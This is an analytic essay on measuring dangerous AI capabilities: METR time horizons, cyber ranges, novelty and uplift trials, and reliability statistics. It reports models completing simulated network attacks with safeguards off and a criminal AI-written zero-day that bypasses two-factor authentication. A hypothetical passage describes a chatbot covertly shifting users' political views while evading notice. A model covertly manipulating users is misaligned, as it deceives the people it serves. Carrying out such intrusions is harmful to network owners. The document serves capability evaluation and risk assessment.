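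The notice also lists about a hundred internet addresses connected with the attacks, the kind of evidence critics said Anthropic's report lacked. Publishing the addresses lets any organisation check its records for them, although the FBI cautions that attackers change addresses and innocent users may inherit the old ones.

The most prominent of the frameworks is ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), citing The Hacker News, says that a scan of the internet found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control consoles, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after GitHub stopped hosting the tool on 8 October. This is decent evidence that the tool kept spreading after GitHub removed it, but much weaker evidence about attacks, since some of the consoles belong to researchers and security testers, and the count does not show what anyone did with them. People also still choose the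 targets and supervise the attacks.

The British evidence fits the view that volume can increase harm even when attackers use no new methods. But neither the NCSC's warning nor the FBI's includes a success rate or the loss per success, so readers cannot calculate the expected harm or compare it with the severe harm that AI companies' thresholds describe.

### A hypothetical case of persuasion

More activity does not always mean more harm, even when every attempt reaches its target. A hypothetical chatbot might argue covertly against its users' views on a policy for weeks and move their opinion by 1 percentage point, yet move it by 20 points in a single conversation where it argues openly.

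Anyone who judged the danger by how long each person had used the chatbot would rank the two the wrong way round.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If a 1-point shift means that one person in a hundred changes sides, a chatbot company that covertly shifted 100 million users by 1 point would change a million minds. Open conversations that shifted a million people by 20 points would change 200,000. The covert campaign would have the larger total effect, but only if nobody noticed what the chatbot was doing.

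## Measuring how long and complex a task an AI can finish

Functional depth is how long, difficult and interdependent a piece of work an AI system can carry to a working result by itself, which a count of attacks does not show. It differs from function points, which describe a finished program rather than the ability of whoever wrote it. The two best-developed ways to measure depth are METR's time horizon, which uses software tasks that people have also done, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack.

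### Long chains and hard insights

Depth is different from the amount a system writes or does. VoidLink's rootkit, for example, was hard to write but is only about 1% of the code. The number of steps doesn't measure depth either. An agent that guesses 10,000 passwords takes 10,000 steps, but no guess builds on the one before, so 10,000 agents could do the same job with one guess each.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a task as long only if it cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. By that rule, 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

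Depth also differs from the difficulty of the hardest single step. Suppose two jobs each take an expert 20 hours. In the first, she takes over a network in 40 routine half-hour steps, each of which needs the access she gained in the one before. In the second, she breaks an encryption scheme by thinking for 19 hours until she sees the flaw, then writing it up in the last hour. The network job tests whether a system can keep track of its work and recover from mistakes, while the encryption job tests whether it can come up with the key idea. A model may be good at one and hopeless at the other, but both jobs score the same when measured in hours.

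### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, and METR has since enlarged the set to about 230. In one three-second task, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script. In one eight-hour task, it must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, ideally thirtyfold.

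METR starts by timing people on its tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. If a task has no successful times, a researcher estimates its length.

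A model then attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. A task counts for less if it belongs to a large family of similar ones, so 16 tasks from one family together weigh as much as four unrelated tasks. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the model's record. This is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, but with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty instead of an estimate from the AI results. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

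Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 goes through all three points, so the 50% horizon is four hours and the 80% horizon is one hour. The table compares this model with a second one whose curve has the same h but a shallower slope.

| Human time | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.5 |
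|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

The shallower model's 80% horizon is only 15 minutes, although it is more likely than the other to finish a 16-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

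### A working week, give or take

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought that forecast was much too conservative.

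Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest estimates in an update on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is presumably the 50% horizon, which METR normally reports first. It fits the earlier figures, since there was time for almost two doublings in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, and two doublings would raise 12 hours to 48.

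The 80% horizon is much shorter and harder to estimate. In Kwa and colleagues' data, it was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, it was a little over an hour, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, these ratios would put its 80% horizon between 4 and 10 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index to METR's scale and gets 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September.

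Even the 50% figures have very wide margins. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that the estimate fell to about 7 hours without the publicly available tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done especially well, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, so leaked answers may not be the explanation.

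A better record can also lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts higher success rates on long tasks.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose recorded times are too high, which inflates the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

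ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28–47%. If both corrections are right, they nearly cancel. ErnestScribbler also calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of improvement is much better established than any particular model's horizon.

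METR has also been running out of long tasks. It wrote in February 2026 that the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less, so it had to build much longer ones. In May, when it added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer, but checking those estimates by timing three people on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, more than twice what METR used for the whole original study.

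### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and they generally are. In Kwa and colleagues' study, the logarithm of human time explained about four fifths of the variation in models' average success across tasks. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate the two ends. Difficulty can also vary a lot among tasks of the same length, as GPT-5's results on tasks that take people about two hours show.

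*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that this variation makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long, because difficult tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. METR found that other reasonable curves would often raise the 80% horizons, by up to a factor of two. The two analyses disagree even about the direction of the error, so it would be unwise to set a safety threshold that depends on an 80% horizon being accurate to within a factor of several.

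Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

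How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, so a horizon of one working week refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer a week. That makes the horizon a poor guide to whether AI could replace an experienced employee, but a better guide to whether it could carry out a cyberattack, because an intruder usually doesn't know the network either.

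### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

The November update included tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation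 set for its employees.

Naam compares METR's scale with internal OpenAI and Google figures on how their models perform in real use. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes.

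Some of this gap may not reflect ability. Naam's longer horizons are extrapolations, and real work includes jobs that nobody could do as specified. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.8/0.85). In the example with β = 1, this reduces its measured 80% horizon from one hour to 15 minutes. But even a fourfold correction would leave an eightfold gap between the benchmark and OpenAI's own experience, so a model with a week-long horizon probably cannot do a week of ordinary research.

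The objection is weaker for hacking. A researcher may wait months to learn whether an experiment was worth running, but an intruder can usually tell at once whether a stolen password works. Developers have improved models fastest on work that gives this kind of clear feedback. But a defended network is messy in other ways, because defenders may notice the attack and respond.

### Attacks on simulated networks

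A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The AI Security Institute has experts build a network of machines, services and flaws, arranged in a chain that starts just after an attacker has gained access. A password found on one machine might unlock a second, which holds the key to a third.

The AI Security Institute first compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a company network described earlier, and Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With 10 million tokens, average progress on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps.

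Progress rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved progress by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular skill, only money for the tokens. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, it would average 15.6 steps at 100 million tokens, 5.8 more than at 10 million. If each further tenfold increase added another 5.8 steps, it would need about 70 billion tokens to average 32. Within months, a newer model, Mythos Preview, made a budget that large unnecessary.

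Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* report the later results. The table also includes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, whose results came out on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Range | Runs that completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first test | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
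| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later test | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later test | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten runs, Mythos Preview's 3 and 6 successes could reflect the same underlying success rate. The change from Sol to Astra is far too large to explain that way. Irregular saw a smaller jump between the same two models on its long attack scenarios, where the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, performed well below the newest leading models on The Last Ones.

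Zero Energy is harder than earlier tests because it has stronger security controls and its designers did not build in a route for the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found a route without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. If the model were available without safeguards, even a petty criminal could afford to try it on many networks at that price.

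The institute had switched off those safeguards for the test, so the result does not apply to the public version. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. The earlier ranges had no active defenders either, so ranges are a better guide to attacks on neglected networks than on closely monitored ones. Zero Energy is also already too easy to show which of the two Astra models is more capable.

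### What partial progress is worth

An average number of steps is harder to interpret than a completed attack. A model that always stops after 16 of 32 steps has the same average as one that completes all 32 in half its runs and none in the others, but only the second ever takes over the network. In its first test on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed three of ten runs, so its seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18 steps.

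Those 18 steps may be useless to a gang that needs control of every machine before it can demand a ransom, but more than enough for a spy who finds the customer database halfway through, or for a criminal who can stop after the first few steps and sell the access to other criminals. A range would be more informative if its designers also recorded what an attacker could do at each stage, such as read staff email or switch off the backups.

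Steps also vary in size, because the designer decides where one ends and the next begins. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step range but did not complete a seven-step one. Zero Energy has no planted route, so it has no fixed list of steps to count.

### Short tasks that do great harm

Measuring the length and complexity of the tasks an AI can finish fixes much, but not all, of the problem with inferring danger from output volume. Under a time horizon or a completed range, failed attempts get no credit for the tokens or requests they used, so these measures track the work accomplished far better than activity does. Both are also used to find the point at which a system stops succeeding, which is much closer to the hardest thing it can do than a total of easy successes. However, a suite made up mostly of long chains may be a poor test of hard insights, and a model may be able to do more than the longest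 task available.

It is still unclear whether ability tracks harm. A time horizon would rank tasks by their length, but a short task can do more harm than a long one. Speeding up a trading tool takes an expert eight hours and endangers nobody, while deleting a hospital's backups might take an intruder ten minutes. Someone who has nearly finished building a weapon may lack only the answer to one question, which a specialist could give in a short conversation.

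Time horizons also don't measure how many copies of a model can work at once. A thousand copies of a model with a one-hour horizon probably could not debug a system that takes one expert a thousand hours to understand, but they could each spend an hour searching a different company's network for a forgotten key.

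## Measuring whether a result is new

Solutions a model remembered raise its time horizon as much as solutions it worked out. The difference matters for danger because a remembered attack may fail on a target that differs from the original, and criminals can often get published attacks without AI. To measure novelty, testers have to separate three senses of "new", because each needs a different test.

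### Three senses of "new"

A result is new to the model if neither the answer nor a close copy was in its training data. It is new to the world if nobody had found it before. It is new in effect if it lets someone do something that existing tools did not.

A result can be new to the person who produces it without being new to the world, as when a student proves a theorem from 1890 without having read about it. Similarly, an AI system that talks a beginner through a standard laboratory method adds nothing new to the world, but the beginner may now be able to do something they couldn't do with search engines and videos.

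A result that is new to the world is normally new to the model too, because the model had no answer to memorise. The exception is when the model trained on unpublished documents that contain the result. It could then reproduce the result from memory, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

### Ruling out memory and old ideas

The most direct test for memorisation is to set tasks written after the model's training ended, as OpenAI did with recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Comparing results on old and new tasks also gives a rough estimate of how much the model memorised. Suppose a model solves 80% of the old tasks and 60% of equally difficult new ones. If it always solves the tasks it memorised and solves 60% of the rest, the memorised share m satisfies

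m + 0.6(1 − m) = 0.8

so m is 0.5. A gap of only 20 percentage points could mean that the model had memorised half of the old tasks.

Mathematicians tried a similar approach in February 2026 with a challenge called First Proof. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that they chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data and gave entrants a week. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Using new questions makes memorised answers less likely, but a model may still solve them with a method published decades ago.

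For code, testers can search public collections for near-copies. A common method cuts each program into overlapping runs of, say, five tokens and calculates

similarity = runs found in both programs / runs found in either

If one program has 100 distinct runs, another has 80, and they share 60, the similarity is 60/120, or 0.5. Renaming the variables breaks many matches without changing what the program does, so better tools replace all names with a placeholder first.

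Padding is harder to correct for. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that contain decoy code generated by a language model. LONGSTREAM has 32 pieces of code that check the computer's daylight saving setting, which is irrelevant to its purpose. Such filler makes a program look less like known malware without changing the harmful part. The lack of a close match is therefore poor evidence that a program is new, though a close match is still good evidence of copying.

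Experts can recognise an old idea in a new form, but their time is scarce. For First Proof's second round in June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade answers to ten problems. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Johnson (2026) reports that seven of the ten got a passing grade across four AI systems. Reviewers are also limited to comparing a result with work they know about.

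### Uplift trials

Researchers can test whether AI has a new effect by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. They call the difference uplift, a word Google also uses in the name of its cyber threshold.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Apart from safety training, participants received only goals and had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to have internet access without AI, and 77 to have internet access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with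 the safety classifiers off. The assessors did not know who was in which group.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, one of which was growing cells.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed cell culture, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

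The AI group completed the core tasks at 0.79 times the other group's rate, but so few people succeeded that the 95% range runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or raising them more than two and a half times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group by a standard calculation, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

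Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. These results suggest a modest benefit.

The trial also shows how volume can mislead. People with AI sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used more tokens were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. In the DNA assembly task, the AI group placed their first orders for materials sooner than the other group but asked for the right materials at about the same rate, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

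AI made a much larger difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), where all the work was on a computer. Across eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). The two trials measured different things, so their ratios are not directly comparable, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a model can supply answers but not the manual skill that lab work requires.

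Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than the beginners using them. An uplift trial can therefore understate the danger from a system that can do the work without a person. Both studies are from February 2026 or earlier, and the models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, so the small uplift it found may not hold for current models.

*Beyond Automation* (2026) studied skilled penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. With a language model, they got better results on average but strayed much more often into systems they had no permission to test. Anyone who measured productivity by counting the systems they probed would have counted those violations as extra productivity.

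The size of the uplift also depends on the comparison. If five models in a row each make an attacker 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, even though the attacker ends up about 3.7 times (1.3⁵) as likely to succeed. A fixed baseline, such as using the internet without AI, would show the total increase, although fewer and fewer people work that way.

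### A zero-day exploit in a single script

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. Its Threat Intelligence Group found the exploit while investigating crime groups that were planning a mass attack together. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems.

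The script contained tutorial-style explanations, a textbook layout and a severity score that a model seems to have invented. Based on these signs, Google has high confidence that AI helped discover and exploit the flaw. It does not think the model was its own Gemini.

The signs are stronger evidence that AI wrote the code than that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. The type of flaw is some evidence that AI found it. The tool's developer had added an exception to the login check that trusted something it should not have. Conventional scanners look for crashes and mishandled input, so they tend to miss flaws in code that runs as written. A language model may detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the login check, though a careful human reader could too.

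As far as anyone knows, the flaw was new, because the tool's maker had to write a patch after Google reported it. An attacker still needed a valid password to use this zero-day, so it would have made stolen passwords more useful but would not have opened every installation. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by finding the script first, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' errors probably interfered with the exploit too.

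One script is far more informative here than thousands of lines of ordinary malware would have been, because the maker didn't know about the flaw, which is evidence that the result is new. But a single case can't show how often criminals succeed at this or how many other attempts produced nothing.

### An enzyme system that may have been found twice

The September 2026 enzyme announcement came with much larger numbers. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that they analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences, and The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. None of these totals helps establish whether the system they found was new.

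The agents were looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that an ordinary search program sorts enzymes by features its designers chose in advance, so it misses oddities they did not foresee. Claude read the DNA itself and noticed an unusual pattern of units, each about 200 letters long, repeated one after another beside the enzyme's gene. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

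Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed that the finding was new. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that Mestre says he described the system in 2022. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

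If Mestre is right about the date, the system was not new, because a team in Copenhagen had already found it. That affects who deserves the credit, but it matters little for judging what Claude can do, since finding something independently shows the same ability whether or not someone else found it first. The evidence would be much weaker if Claude had seen the answer in training, or if Anthropic's scientists had steered it towards the right enzymes.

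Yoon and colleagues' records support independent discovery. The session transcripts show Claude examining the sequences and picking out the repeats, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude therefore probably did recognise the pattern, though this evidence can't fully establish why the agents were looking there. Searching the published literature would not have settled the dispute either, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished.

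The enzyme system's function was still unknown when Anthropic announced it. Bassi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that its usefulness, if any, is therefore unclear, so nobody can yet say that it does anything new.

### Thirty-two of a hundred open problems

Counting solved open problems in mathematics does measure novelty. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The recent pace is 64 a year, at least 70 times the earlier average.

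Because the list of the hundred most-discussed problems is fixed, the ones that remain open are part of the result. A company that chooses which results to announce can leave out its failures. When OpenAI published ten proofs in the summer of 2026, it did not say how many other problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026). Ten proofs from ten attempts would be very different evidence from ten out of a thousand.

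For its next release, OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 372 of about 4,000, or 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. The rate may be lower simply because the problems were harder. Only 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% were special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

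Partial solutions also complicate counts based on fixed lists. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which AI models ranked by importance, marks 243 entries as open with some subcases solved. Counting these as solved would add nearly half the list to the total. The list also ranks some problems separately from the larger problems that contain them, so one proof may solve several entries. Such overlap makes a count less informative, just as near-identical test tasks provide less evidence than the same number of distinct tasks.

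The problems on djbinder's list are also hard. Many mathematicians had worked on them, and the slow progress before 2026 gives a baseline that most counts of AI output lack. Because the problems were open, there were no published solutions for a model to memorise. The results are hard to dismiss as brute search. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human ones.

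Finally, mathematicians can check the answers. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn 3 results and repaired 14 others. Counts of vulnerabilities found by AI have none of these advantages, because nobody knows how many remain and many candidates still await review.

The count is still an incomplete measure of AI's ability. People contributed to some of the results. For example, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November while working with internal Claude models. The count also weights all problems equally, including this one.

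### Harm without novelty, and novelty without harm

These proofs are some of the best evidence that AI can produce results new to the world, and they have done no evident harm. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results. One was a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but even for a trillion data points the formula implies that the method reduces the computation by far less than one part in a billion. Aaronson does expect some of the ideas to have practical value once people understand them. Results like these are a reason to take seriously the possibility that AI will find new methods in more dangerous fields, but they do not measure the danger there.

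Attacks that use known methods can do great damage but would score low on novelty. Slammer used a flaw that already had a patch, and the GTG-1002 attackers relied largely on existing open-source tools.

The third sense of "new" can still capture part of this danger. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean hacking group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. The vulnerabilities were already public, but Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. If so, the group gained an ability that was new in effect.

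## Measuring how often a system succeeds

A new result shows that a system has done something once. Reliability is how often it succeeds on repeated tries, and an average score can hide this. Suppose two systems each attempt 100 tasks, ten times per task, and both succeed on 50% of attempts. System A solves the same 50 tasks every time and never solves the others. System B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

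| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten tries | 50% | 99.9% |
| Tasks solved on all ten tries | 50% | 0.1% |

System A is better for work that nobody will check, if its owner knows which 50 tasks it can do, while System B is better when one success is enough. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never, which would distinguish the two systems.

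A system can also be consistently wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, separates cases where every attempt reaches the right verdict from cases where every attempt reaches the same wrong one.

### At least once and every time

If a system solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

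chance of success on all k tries = p^k

Testers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that every try fails is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05 and 50 tries, the chance that every try fails is 8% (0.95^50), so the system has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A much better system, with p = 0.9, has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.9^10).

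A system's chance of succeeding at least once can be much higher than its chance of succeeding every time, even over a few tries. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three tries, it has a 97% chance of at least one success and a 34% chance of three successes.

Rare abilities are easy to miss in a short test. If a model succeeds at an attack 1% of the time, a tester who runs it ten times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures (0.99^10). An attacker who runs it several hundred times will probably succeed at least once.

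Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a better estimate. If c of n runs succeeded, count the ways to choose k of the n runs, and find the share of those choices that include at least one success:

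pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose 2 of 10 runs succeeded and the tester wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The simpler method gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Both methods give zero if none of the ten runs succeeded, so neither can rule out an ability that would first appear in the hundredth run.

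### How failure compounds along a chain

Many tasks are chains in which one failed step ends the attempt. If every step succeeds with the same probability, the chance of completing the chain is that probability raised to the number of steps. Small improvements in each step can therefore greatly increase the chance of completing the chain.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
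| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this idea to time horizons. If each extra minute a task would take a human carries the same risk of failure for a model, the model's 50% horizon is like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and its 80% horizon should be about a third as long. The 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured were shorter than that.

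Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data fitted a more flexible curve:

probability of success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and κ sets how the risk per minute changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is smaller. For AI agents, κ was about 0.6.

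For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the constant-risk curve predicts a 6% success rate on 160-hour tasks, while the curve with κ = 0.6 predicts 20%. But the second curve predicts many more failures on short tasks. Its 99% horizon, the length of task the model can complete 99% of the time, is about 2 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for the constant-risk curve. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as the κ = 0.6 curve does. None of these figures is reliable enough to use for an operation that has to work 99% of the time.

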